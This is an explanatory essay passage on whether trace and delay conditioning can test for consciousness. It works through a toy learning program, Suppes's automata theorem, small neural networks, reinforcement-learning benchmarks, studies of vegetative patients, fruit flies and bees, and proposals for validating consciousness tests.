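The program divides time into steps of 250 ms. It can receive two sounds, a tone and a noise, and it has six inputs for each. The first input is on if the sound is playing now, the second if the sound played one step ago, and so on up to five steps ago. At every step, the program shifts this record along by one place and drops the oldest entry. Each input has a weight, which starts at zero. When a puff of air comes, the program changes the weight of any input that is on at that moment:

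w ← w + α(US − w)

Here US stands for the puff and equals 1, and the learning rate α is 0.3. Each pairing therefore moves the weight 30% of the remaining distance towards 1.

In Lovibond and colleagues' trace trials, the tone lasts 250 ms and the puff starts 1,250 ms after the tone starts. When the puff arrives, only the input "tone five steps ago" is on, so only its weight changes. The program blinks if that weight is at least 0.5.

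| Pairing | Weight before | Calculation | Weight after | Early blink on this trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) | 0.30 | No |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) | 0.51 | No |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) | 0.66 | Yes |

When "tone four steps ago" is on, the program checks the weight of "tone five steps ago", the input that will come on next. If it waited for that input to come on, it would blink at the same time as the puff, which is too late. From the third trial, it blinks 1,000 ms after the start of the tone, 250 ms before the puff. Lovibond and colleagues would have counted that blink as a conditioned response.

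The noise has its own six weights. No puff ever comes within five steps of the noise, so all six stay at zero. In Knuttinen and colleagues' procedure, which had 60 trials of each sound, the program would blink early on 58 of the tone trials and none of the noise trials. Its differential score would be 97, compared with about 40 for the young people who knew the rule and had the same one-second gap.

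### Removing the program's memory

Suppose an engineer deletes the inputs for the past and leaves only "tone now" and "noise now". In a trace trial, no input is on when the puff comes, so no weight changes and the program never learns. In a delay trial, the tone is still playing when the puff comes, so the weight of "tone now" rises to 0.30 and then 0.51, and the program blinks early from the third trial. Clark and Squire's amnesic patients also learned normally without a gap and failed to learn with one.

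The damaged program is a cruder learner than the patients because it cannot distinguish the start of a tone from the end. It blinks as soon as the tone begins, whereas a well-trained person blinks shortly before the puff. The full program also blinks too early in delay conditioning. A counter that ran only while the tone was playing would correct the timing, but the damaged program still could not learn to link a tone to a puff that came after a gap.

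Any system that keeps its record of the past in a separate store will lose trace conditioning but keep delay conditioning when that store is damaged. The results from amnesic patients are therefore consistent with an unconscious store as well as a conscious one. The program does not explain Clark and Squire's other finding, that healthy people who did not know the rule also failed to learn across the gap.

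### One stored bit and a timer

Koch's delay test is even easier to program. A robot could pass the two-box version, with its five-second wait, by following three instructions:

1. When the food is visible, store 1 if it is on the left and 0 if it is on the right.
2. Start a timer, and stay still until it reaches five seconds.
3. Go left if the stored number is 1 and right if it is 0.

The timer holds back the immediate response, and the stored number carries the information across the wait. The robot needs no training.

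The robot would also match Koch's prediction about disabling neurons. If an engineer disconnected the stored bit, the robot could still go straight to food it could see, but after a delay it would have to guess. In a mouse, that result might persuade an experimenter that the disabled cells were the neurons of consciousness.

The robot also weakens Koch's argument that a skull has no room for all the zombie agents a mammal would need. Handling different delays need not take more agents, because an engineer can make the robot wait eight seconds instead of five by changing the number in its timer. The robot could also use the same stored bit for any other choice between two actions. A brain could add delays to its automatic behaviour with little extra machinery and without a general planner.

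### Planning programs and Suppes's theorem

The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised this kind of objection in November 2003, in the blog post *Christof Koch, Zombie-Monger*. He was working from Wertheim's newspaper profile and short summaries, because Koch's book had not yet come out, and he admitted that he might have missed the point. His first examples were the planning programs that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built in the 1950s. He also cited a 1960 book by Miller, Galanter and Pribram, whose computational account of planning relies on a form of short-term memory. He then used a theorem by the philosopher Patrick Suppes to argue that simple stimulus-response systems can learn to do the same things, in which case a zombie could meet all of Koch's criteria.

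The theorem is about finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Stimulus-response theory, which dominated experimental psychology until the mid-1950s, tried to explain behaviour by how reinforcement strengthens links between stimuli and responses. Some linguists claimed that such a theory could not, even in principle, explain how people learn a language. In reply, *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (Suppes, 1969) proved that for any finite automaton whose states can all be reached, there is a stimulus-response model that comes to have the automaton's structure as training continues without limit. Shalizi dates the theorem to 1967, but the paper appeared in October 1969, and a later survey by Suppes also gives 1969.

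Suppes showed how a system made only of stimuli and responses can have a memory by letting the learner's last response stand for its internal state. The learner then becomes conditioned to the combination of what it just did and what it now perceives. His example is a rat in a maze with a black or white card at each junction.

| Last turn | Card at this junction | Turn that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
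| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

A black card means "repeat the last turn" and a white card means "switch". The card alone doesn't determine which way to go, so the rat has to remember one bit of information between junctions, which is the direction of its last turn. Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether a rat could learn this. Two researchers trained a pair of pigeons on a task of this type, and the birds produced runs of several hundred responses with fewer than 1% errors.

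In Suppes's terms, ordinary classical conditioning is a trivial automaton with one input and one state. Trace conditioning requires more states because the input stays the same during the silence, so the automaton needs a different state for each step to blink at the right one. If the states are responses, the learner has to make a different response at each step, and each response cues the next. A dog that keeps its nose pointed at the right box uses its body as a memory in a similar way.

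Arbib, a critic of Suppes who offered a simpler proof of the theorem, said he did not believe memory has to return through the input in this way. The theorem shows only that memory can work this way.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. It describes the result of unlimited training, whereas Koch's test excludes extensive training. The original proof assumed that the teacher indicates the correct response on each trial, but *Learning theory for probabilistic automata and register machines* describes a later version in which the learner is told only whether its response was right. In *Current Directions in Mathematical Learning Theory*, Suppes extended the result to everything a computer can compute, and stressed that learning at a realistic speed would require a carefully organised hierarchy of concepts.

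So Koch could accept the theorem and keep his test. The planning programs are the stronger part of Shalizi's case because they did not have to learn to plan from scratch. The robot with the stored bit does not have to learn anything either.

### A memory made of seven neurons

Two neurons that excite each other can also store the bit, because they can keep firing after a signal stops. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, used tiny circuits like this to make a general objection to theories of consciousness. They argue that for each leading theory, one can describe a very small network that has the property the theory treats as crucial but that nobody would want to call conscious.

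| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Two-way (recurrent) connections | 2 neurons |
| A loop between perception and action | 2 neurons, working as a thermostat |
| Synchronised firing | 3 neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable state and supports working memory | 7 neurons |
| A certain complexity of connections | 9 neurons |

The seven-neuron network has three neurons that compete, three that feed them and one that controls how closely an input has to match. The competition resembles the one between groups of neurons in Crick and Koch's later theory. Crick and Koch also required the winning group to influence the planning regions, but a few more neurons could stand in for those regions.

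Herzog and colleagues consider several further requirements that might exclude simple models. A model can meet a requirement for attention with just one extra input from a second group of cells. Requiring cognition does not help much, because a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. Requiring more neurons does not help much either, since ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three. Herzog and colleagues think properties such as recurrence and complexity are necessary for consciousness, but that something still has to be added.

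The argument relies on the intuition that seven neurons are not conscious. Herzog and colleagues give no independent evidence for this, though they don't need any against a theorist who agrees. Their argument is also about theories of what consciousness consists of, while Koch proposed a test, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Smoke, for example, can be a good sign of fire in a forest even though a theatre machine makes smoke without fire. A seven-neuron memory refutes the claim that consciousness is nothing more than short-term memory, but it refutes the test only if unconscious animals often have such a memory.

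### Algorithms that have to find out what to remember

The twelve-input program has an unfair advantage, because its designer decided in advance what it should store. Machine learning researchers have also studied algorithms that have to learn what to store. *From eye-blinks to state construction* (Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues, 2020) turned trace conditioning into a standard problem for testing such algorithms. A signal lasts four time steps, and the US follows an average of 10, 20 or 30 steps after the signal's start. Irrelevant signals also come and go at random. At every step, the algorithm has to predict the coming US, and a good prediction rises as the US approaches.

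One algorithm received only the signals present at each moment. Its prediction stayed close to zero throughout the gap, as it would in the program without a memory. Algorithms that received hand-designed, fading traces of earlier signals did well at all three intervals.

Recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, had a harder task because they had to learn what to retain. At the longest interval, none of the networks did well with the usual training method, which uses only a limited number of past steps. A method that needs far more computation taught one type of network to predict accurately at every interval. Each run lasted two million steps, or at least 15,000 trials.

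Samani and Sutton (2021), in *Learning Agent State Online with Recurrent Generate-and-Test*, had an algorithm build its own traces by trial and error. Each trace follows a simple rule:

new value = ψ × old value + (1 − ψ) × source

If ψ is 0.9, a signal that lasts one step leaves a trace of 0.1, which fades to 0.09 and then 0.081. A trace can also have another trace as its source, in which case it rises more slowly and lasts longer. The algorithm creates traces at random, keeps those that carry the most weight in its predictions and replaces some of the rest. With 100 to 300 features, it learned to predict the US accurately at intervals of 10, 20 and 30 steps. Each experiment ran for 20,000 trials.

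Bridging one known gap is easy, but researchers are still looking for a general method that learns what to store with a reasonable amount of computation. Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, used a prediction benchmark based on animal learning to compare kinds of memory that require less computation.

### Koch's answer about machines

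Koch anticipated this question in the chapter in *Engineering & Science*, where his imaginary interviewer asks whether the delay test would distinguish a conscious machine from one that is only pretending. Koch replies that the test may separate reflexive systems from conscious ones among living organisms but not among machines. He is confident about animals partly because they are similar to humans, whereas machines have a different design and origin. On this reading, the small program isn't a counterexample to his claims.

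This is a fair reply for machines, but it doesn't fully defend the test in animals. The program shows that bridging a delay takes little machinery, and evolution could produce a two-neuron loop or a slow-changing synapse in an animal with no experiences. That simplicity is a reason to think that some unconscious animals would pass, but we can't infer from it how many. An animal that seldom gains anything by waiting might never evolve even a mechanism this simple.

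Koch's description of a machine that might be conscious includes much more than a delay. He imagines a robot with a planner that represents its surroundings, its own body and any relevant memories. The robot also learns which events are good or bad for it. If heat lowered its supply voltage, for example, a high temperature would matter to the robot rather than being just a number. Koch thinks such a robot "might have some level of proto-consciousness". By contrast, a puff in the blinking program is only the number 1, and it does the program no harm.

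Koch doesn't mention waiting in his description. A robot with all the abilities he describes would probably pass a delay test, but he would credit it with proto-consciousness because of its planner and goals.

### Does ruling out extensive learning help?

The condition that an organism must pass "without extensive learning" would exclude most of the benchmark algorithms, which had thousands of trials, but not the robot, which had none. The blinking program needs two pairings, while Knuttinen and colleagues gave their human participants 60. If the condition only limits the number of training trials, the program meets it more easily than people do.

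Koch might mean that the task should be new, so that no ready-made routine can handle it. The robot would then fail as soon as the experimenter used three boxes, or put the food in the box opposite the one indicated. This is a better condition, but the experimenter has to know which routines the organism already has. One can ask a robot's designer, but an animal's routine may have come from evolution. A species whose prey hides may be born able to remember for a few seconds where something disappeared. Such an animal could pass the two-box test on its first attempt for much the same reason as the robot.

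A sensible experimenter would therefore vary the signals, the actions and the length of the wait, and choose combinations the species is unlikely to meet in nature. But that is a series of tests of flexible behaviour, which is much more complicated than the simple test Koch had in mind.

### Could the program be slightly conscious?

Another reply is to accept the result and say that the program has a tiny amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues attribute a view like this to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who allows that every small recurrent network might have some. They object that it is then unclear how to count consciousnesses. Suppose two three-neuron networks each have their own consciousness, and someone connects them. The combined network might have one consciousness, or two, or a new one for every loop. This is a real difficulty for the view, but it does not show that it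 is false.

Bryson, in *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, makes a more careful case for modest machine consciousness. She builds small AI systems, and takes her title from a remark by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People accept that a robot hand is a hand, she notes, although it is nothing like a human one, but they refuse to say the same about a robot brain. She proposes that a conscious system must have:

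1. several processes running at once that compete for attention;
2. a special process that applies to the one selected;
3. a function for that special process, probably deciding what to do next;
4. a record of the selected item in episodic memory, the memory of particular events, at least for a while.

She thinks some humanoid robots of the time, which talked with people and picked objects from a table, probably met all four in a crude way.

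The blinking program fails Bryson's criteria because it has no competing processes and its weights do not record any particular trial. Someone who accepts her view can still deny that the program is conscious. She also points out that if consciousness were only perfect memory and recall, a video recorder would have it. Her definition is about function, and she says it is neutral about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Meeting it would not show that a robot feels anything, but Koch's test was supposed to be about feeling.

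Accepting that the program is conscious also makes the delay test almost useless. If storing one bit is enough for consciousness, then a kitchen timer is conscious too, and passing the test no longer helps anyone decide which animals or patients have the kind of experience they were worried about.

### Would more demanding behaviour help?

Shalizi suspected that Koch's standard for sophisticated behaviour was far too low. The human experiments provide a stricter one, because people in trace conditioning blinked most after several tones without a puff, when they most expected one. A version of the program that also learned from missing puffs would instead stop blinking after one tone alone, which would lower its weight from 0.66 to 0.46. An experimenter could use this difference to tell the program from a person, unless a programmer who knew about the experiment added a line that made a blink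 more likely after each missing puff.

A verbal report is no harder to fake, because one more instruction could make the program answer "true" to the questionnaire item "the tone predicted the puff" whenever the weight was above 0.5. Requiring a longer memory wouldn't rule out a simple program either. A program can remember ten signals by storing them in a list. It doesn't need a table of every possible sequence, which would have over a million entries if there were four kinds of signal.

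This problem also affects other ways of assessing consciousness. In *A Cognitive Scientist's guide to Machine Consciousness*, Palminteri and Wu discuss a review in which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues looked for processes from leading theories of consciousness in AI systems. Palminteri and Wu report that the reviewers judged language models not to be conscious because they lacked several of these processes. One process on the list was recurrent processing, which the two-neuron network also has. Such a list can still be useful if a missing process counts against consciousness, but toy systems make it hard to treat the presence of a process as good evidence for consciousness.

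Palminteri and Wu want to judge machines by behaviour, since that is how people judge one another. They think no single test can be decisive, and they accept that more evidence may be needed for a machine than for an animal because people start out more doubtful about machines. This is reasonable, but the weight of the evidence also depends on how likely the behaviour would be without consciousness. If a programmer designed a system to respond correctly after five seconds, it would almost certainly do so whether or not it was conscious, so the response is almost no evidence of consciousness. Behaviour that nobody designed or trained a system to produce would be stronger evidence.

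It isn't clear what the delay test would be for a language model. The model takes the earlier conversation, up to some limit, as input for each word it produces. A message from five minutes ago is still available to it, much as the outstretched hand would be if it stayed in view. To test the model's memory, the experimenter would have to delete the message.

Koch later rejected behavioural tests for machines altogether. In the abstract of a 2018 talk published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he argued that a computer able to pass a demanding Turing test would still not be conscious. He gave three reasons. Intelligent behaviour is different from experience. Studies of patients indicate that intelligence and self-monitoring depend on the front of the cortex, while experience depends on the back. And integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system's physical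 parts affect one another, predicts that conventional computers will experience nothing even if they can simulate human behaviour. He thought human-level consciousness would need neuromorphic hardware, whose physical layout is modelled on the brain.

The third reason will persuade only people who accept a disputed theory. The second is a problem for the delay test even in animals. In 2004, Koch believed that passing the test revealed a planning module closely linked to consciousness, and he placed planning in the frontal lobes. If experience arises at the back of the brain and planning at the front, an animal could have experiences without being able to plan across a delay. It might also be able to plan without having experiences, depending on how closely the two regions work together, which the test does not measure.

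## What does a pass show in an animal or an unresponsive patient?

A program of a few lines can link two stimuli across a delay, so a pass does not prove that a system is conscious. Koch replied that he meant his test for living organisms, which resemble humans in ways that machines do not. How much a pass shows in an animal or a patient therefore depends on how close the resemblance is, and in particular on whether the animal or patient links the stimuli in the way people do.

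### The argument from similarity

The reasoning that takes a result from humans to another creature goes roughly like this:

1. In humans, a certain process lets a person pass, and that process goes with consciousness.
2. Another creature passes.
3. It uses the same process, or one that is similar in the respects that matter for consciousness.
4. So it is probably conscious.

The program fails at step 3 because it only looks up stored numbers, as its author knows. Its case shows that a pass alone is no evidence for step 3. A mouse may still succeed at that step, but an experimenter needs other evidence to show it.

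In their 2011 review, Bekinschtein and colleagues compare learning across a gap to wings, which evolved separately in insects, birds and bats and work differently in each. This kind of learning may have a similar history. The sea slug *Aplysia* needs only a few neurons for it, while rabbits use the hippocampus, the frontal cortex and the cerebellum. Bekinschtein and colleagues use the comparison to defend the test in humans, since an unconscious slug's success doesn't show that people can pass unconsciously. But the comparison also makes the test harder to apply to slugs, because a conscious person's success is equally weak evidence that a slug is conscious.

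This table uses Bayes' rule to show how much the process matters. Its percentages are invented, and all three cases start from a 50% chance of consciousness.

| | Chance of a pass if conscious | Chance of a pass if not conscious | Chance of consciousness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, process unknown | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Mouse, process like the human one | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Program written to pass | 100% | 100% | 50% |

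Starting the program at 50% is far too generous, but it shows that the difference does not come from a prejudice against machines. The result for the mouse depends on the figure in the second column. The guinea pigs that learned without a working forebrain are a reason to put that figure fairly high for short gaps, since they show that a mammal can learn in a simpler way.

Nobody knows which similarities between animals and people matter for consciousness, so researchers look for indirect signs of a shared process. In both mice and people, learning across a gap between stimuli requires the hippocampus, and distraction disrupts this learning more than it disrupts learning without a gap. These signs are some evidence of a shared process, although the hippocampus may be necessary only because the task is hard.

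### Patients who cannot answer

A patient with a brain injury has a human brain, so their similarity to healthy people seems much easier to establish than an animal's. However, the injury may have destroyed the process that healthy people use to pass the test and spared a simpler one.

Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, are awake at times but show no behaviour that suggests awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show small, inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The two states are hard to tell apart, so a test that needed no speech or voluntary movement would be valuable.

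Bekinschtein, Shalóm and colleagues (2009), in *Classical conditioning in the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, tried trace conditioning as a test of consciousness, using two tones and a puff of air to the eye. They tested 22 patients, according to Nafziger (2009) in *Vegetative, But Not, Perhaps, Unconscious*. They recorded the electrical activity of muscle to detect even a weak anticipatory response. As a group, the patients responded much more strongly to the tone that predicted the puff than to the other tone, and the response grew as the puff approached. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol showed no such learning.

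The later review gives individual results for 13 vegetative patients. Two responded only to the correct tone, four responded to both tones, and the other seven apparently did not learn. By the usual standard for a two-signal experiment, only the first two passed.

The test may have detected consciousness that doctors had missed in the patients who learned, or these patients may have learned while unconscious, which would make their results false positives. The researchers prefer the first explanation, mainly because the vegetative patients who learned later regained awareness and the others did not. Bekinschtein suggested in The Scientist's *Can unresponsive brains learn* that conditioning could predict late recovery.

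Later recovery is limited evidence that a patient was conscious when tested, because the patient may have become conscious afterwards. The amount of learning was also related to how much of the cortex had wasted away, so patients with less damage may have been both better learners and more likely to recover. The propofol result is also limited evidence, because propofol interferes with memory as well as consciousness, and a drug that stopped all learning would have produced the same result. It would help to know whether people under the same dose can learn when there is no gap.

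### A touch before a pinch

The largest recent study of this kind, *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues, 2024), comes from a Paris hospital. The researchers wanted a test that a doctor could do at the bedside without equipment. They touched a patient's middle finger for about two seconds, waited about a second, and then pressed hard on the fingernail. They counted patients as anticipating the pain if they pulled the hand away at the touch within three attempts. They then tested the other patients without the gap.

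| Diagnosis | Patients | Anticipated across the gap | Anticipated with or without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimally conscious, no signs of language | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Minimally conscious, some signs of language | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Emerging from the minimally conscious state | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers calculated a likelihood ratio of 16 for anticipation of either kind, which means that a minimally conscious patient was about 16 times as likely to show it as a vegetative one. If a doctor thinks a new patient has a 20% chance of being minimally conscious, or odds of 1 to 4, a positive result raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The estimate is imprecise because only one vegetative patient showed anticipation. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2 to 112, so the doctor's new figure could be anywhere from 33% to 97%.

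These figures come from real patients, unlike the invented ones for mice, but they compare two diagnoses, and a diagnosis is not the same as consciousness. Sangare and colleagues conclude that the sign reveals a state that involves the cortex and does not necessarily reflect conscious processing. The sign also did not predict which patients would recover consciousness within six months. This result does not strictly contradict the earlier finding, because the procedures and patients differed, but it is not the replication that Bekinschtein's suggestion needed.

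The researchers acknowledge that their procedure is not conditioning in the strict sense. It had no comparison touch that was never followed by pain, so a patient with a sore finger might have pulled away from any touch. They excluded one patient who withdrew from every touch, but others may have become sensitive only after the first pinch. For ethical reasons, they told patients beforehand that they would test responses to unpleasant stimuli. Patients who understood some language may have acted on the warning, which might partly explain why nearly all of them passed.

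The gap seems to have made little difference. Of the 24 patients who anticipated the pain, 22 did so across the gap. No patient passed with a gap and failed without one, which Sangare and colleagues took as a sign that the test was valid. But no patient could have done so, because only those who had failed with a gap were tested without one.

A failure is also hard to interpret. Sangare and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15–20% of patients who appear vegetative have brain activity suggesting a higher level of consciousness. If that share held in their group of 24, up to four or five were such patients, yet none of the 24 anticipated the pain across the gap. The test may therefore miss patients who are more conscious than they appear, the ones doctors most need it to detect.

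### Fruit flies in a flight simulator

Koch had thought his test could be used on flies. Flies can be conditioned across gaps far longer than those in human eyeblink studies. Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, attached fruit flies to a pin inside a small sphere and projected images onto its surface. The flies beat their wings as if in flight, and a camera tracked which way they were trying to turn. In each round of training, a fly saw an upright T and an upside-down T at different times. A laser heated the fly from 25 to 35 °C either just before one of the shapes disappeared (delay conditioning) or some seconds afterwards (trace conditioning).

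After seven rounds, both shapes appeared on opposite sides of the fly, which could now steer for 20 seconds. The researchers scored it as follows:

score = (time facing the safe shape − time facing the punished shape) ÷ (total time facing either)

A fly that faced the safe shape for 14 seconds and the punished one for 6 would score 0.4, and a fly with no preference would score zero. In the trace version, flies learned to avoid the punished shape even with a gap of up to about 20 seconds between the shape and the punishment.

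Grover and colleagues then distracted the flies with half-second puffs of air, too gentle to push them off course. The puffs came at the same times in both versions, and only the timing of the heat differed. The puffs impaired learning across a gap but not learning without one. Koch's laboratory had found the same pattern when it distracted mice with a flashing light.

Learning without a gap might have been harder to disturb simply because it was stronger. To rule this out, the researchers made the puffs stronger, longer and more frequent, and also cut the training short. Learning without a gap survived in every case. When they replaced the puffs with a different distraction, using light to activate neurons that normally respond to sound, they again disrupted only trace learning.

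They also found that a ring of neurons in the centre of the fly's brain was necessary for both kinds of learning. As trace conditioning went on, the activity of these neurons faded more slowly after the shape disappeared. Flies in which the activity lasted longer also learned better, and distraction made it fade faster. Blocking production of one type of dopamine receptor in these neurons impaired trace learning but not delay learning.

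This sustained activity is close to what one would expect from Crick and Koch's theory, and closer than what Ahmed and colleagues saw in the hippocampus of mice. Grover and colleagues compare the fly's wiring to a "global neuronal workspace". In the theory of that name, information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain systems at once. The comparison is only suggestive, because activity that outlasts a stimulus can store information, but the experiments do not show that the fly's whole brain has access to it.

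### Is distraction the better test?

Grover's result matters because some philosophers and biologists want to build the test around distraction. Droege and colleagues argued in 2021 that Clark and Squire's experiment depended on it. Gottlieb (2024) explains their reasoning in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*. The silent film drew people's attention away from the sounds, so they didn't notice the rule or learn to blink. The study by Manns, Clark and Squire seemed to confirm this, because people who predicted puffs learned across the gap, while those who predicted their own blinks did not. Attending to their blinks apparently left them too little attention to learn the connection between sound and puff.

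On this view, an animal passes the revised test only if it both learns across the gap under quiet conditions and fails to learn when something distracts it. The failure under distraction is supposed to show that the animal was using attention and not a simple automatic trace.

This is an improvement, since it looks at how the animal solves the task. But a simple system could also produce both results. One example is a memory that holds only the latest signal. If a tone ends and a puff of air follows, the puff replaces the tone, which is then no longer there to be linked with the shock. If the tone is still sounding when the shock comes, it immediately replaces the puff in memory and can be linked with the shock. Like the flies, this system would be distractible in trace conditioning but not in delay conditioning, without having anything that deserves to be called attention.

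Even real attention would not prove that the animal or patient is conscious. Gottlieb points to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. There is evidence that these people can direct attention to the blind part of their visual field.

Recent work has added more species without resolving this. *Trace conditioning*, a 2026 review by Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues, reports that even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can link events several seconds apart. The reviewers conclude that bridging a gap doesn't require a complex nervous system. They also describe a 2025 study of honeybees whose title says that trace conditioning requires "awareness". According to the review, distractors impaired the bees' learning across a gap, which is more direct evidence about attention than about awareness.

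Honeybees are not always good at this kind of task. *Analysis of fast calcium dynamics of honey bee olfactory coding* describes an experiment in which bees smelled an odour and received a reward 7 seconds after the odour began, when it was no longer present. They learned only weakly, and what they learned was not specific to that odour. Bees that received the reward while the odour was still present did much better.

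### Unlimited associative learning

If learning across a gap is too easy, an obvious response is to require more. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed a broader ability, which they call unlimited associative learning, and developed the idea with the philosopher Jonathan Birch in a 2020 paper. Gottlieb describes what an animal with this ability can do:

- It can learn about a combination of features, such as a red and green object that tastes sour.
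- It can learn about new stimuli that have no inborn meaning for it.
- It can learn that one new signal predicts another signal it has already learned about (second-order conditioning).
- It can learn across a gap.
- It can change the value of what it has learned when circumstances change.

Trace conditioning is one item on this list. A bee would have to learn, for example, that a blue square with a lemon scent comes a few seconds before sugar, and then quickly reverse its preference when the same combination begins to predict something bitter. A programmer could make the blinking program do this, but only with considerable additions.

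Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that unlimited associative learning requires a set of capacities that most theorists would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness. These include selective attention, combining features into one object, integrating information over time, making information available throughout the system, assigning value to things, and distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. They call this kind of learning a "transition marker" because finding it in an animal would be evidence that the animal's lineage had completed the evolutionary change from unconscious to conscious life.

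In later work, Birch makes the weaker claim that consciously perceiving a stimulus helps with a cluster of abilities, including trace conditioning and rapid reversal of what an animal has learned. Each ability is then some evidence of consciousness, and several together are better evidence than one. Birch calls this approach "theory-light" because it assumes only that consciousness helps with some abilities, not that any particular theory of consciousness is true.

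Gottlieb thinks this approach relies on theory much more than its proponents admit. The obvious argument for treating trace conditioning as evidence of consciousness is that people who can't report the rule fail to learn. But animals can't report anything, and he considers the human evidence shaky because sleeping people have learned across a gap. The remaining argument is that trace conditioning needs processes such as attention and wide access to information. Whether those processes indicate consciousness depends on the theory one accepts, and Gottlieb argues that trace conditioning clearly counts as evidence on only a few theories. He extends this criticism to the other abilities on the list, because Birch and his co-authors hold that these abilities all rely on the same mechanisms.

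A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a conscious animal would pass 90% of the time, and someone gives 30% credence to theories on which an unconscious animal would pass only 10% of the time and 70% to theories on which it would also pass 90% of the time. Averaged over these theories, an unconscious animal has a 66% chance of passing. A pass would then raise a 50% chance of consciousness to about 58%, compared with 90% for someone certain of the first group of theories.

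Gottlieb's criticism undermines the idea that people who disagree about consciousness should all be persuaded by the same result. A person with good independent reasons to accept one of the favourable theories can still use the marker. Gottlieb also briefly notes a gap in the causal claim. A conscious perception might help an animal learn because of some other property, such as being strong or long-lasting, and an unconscious perception with the same property might help just as much.

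### How could anyone validate the test?

Doctors can check a new blood test for a disease against a biopsy, but they have no comparable way to check a test for consciousness. In the 2024 review *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues discuss how to deal with this problem and stress that a test's rate of false positives depends on the population. Following a spoken command is excellent evidence of consciousness in an injured person but poor evidence in an AI system, so a test that works well in one group won't necessarily work well in another.

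One way to defend a new test is to show that it is a version of an accepted one. Doctors accept that a patient who raises a hand when asked is conscious, so they have reason to accept brain activity showing that a patient imagines playing tennis when asked. This defense works only where the accepted test works, which leaves out animals that don't understand requests. Another defense is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness. But Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, most of them about adult humans, and the theories need tests to support them.

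Their own proposal is to begin with people who can report their experiences and find tests that agree with the reports and with one another. Researchers would then apply these tests to similar groups, such as sleepers, sedated people and patients, revise their confidence in each test, and only then move on to animals. The proposal is modelled on the history of the thermometer. People first checked thermometers against obvious cases, such as boiling water being hotter than ice, and later trusted them over their own sense of warmth.

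This assumes that consciousness has a common underlying nature, as heat does. Even if it does, results from trace conditioning are hard to interpret in the groups closest to awake adults. In awake adults, trace conditioning agrees fairly well with reports of the rule, although delay conditioning may do so too. But people under propofol did not learn, sleepers did, and the studies of patients disagree about recovery. Each result can be explained away, since propofol affects memory and sleepers may dream. But if every result that conflicts with the test can be explained away, the test doesn't yet help anyone decide who is conscious.

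Comparing several tests would help, because different tests are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, a 2019 review, uses six indicators, including goal-directed behaviour, memory for particular events and susceptibility to illusions. None is decisive, and their combined score gives a graded result, somewhat like the scale doctors use for coma. Trace conditioning could be added to such a list as one modest indicator.

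The order in which researchers should move from humans to other species is uncertain. Bayne and colleagues note that a newborn baby may be more similar to an adult human than an octopus is by one measure and less similar by another. For trace conditioning, mammals are the natural next step because they share the hippocampus and much of the rest of the circuit with people. Fruit flies have neither a hippocampus nor a cortex, so comparing them with people depends almost entirely on a similarity in how distraction affects them.
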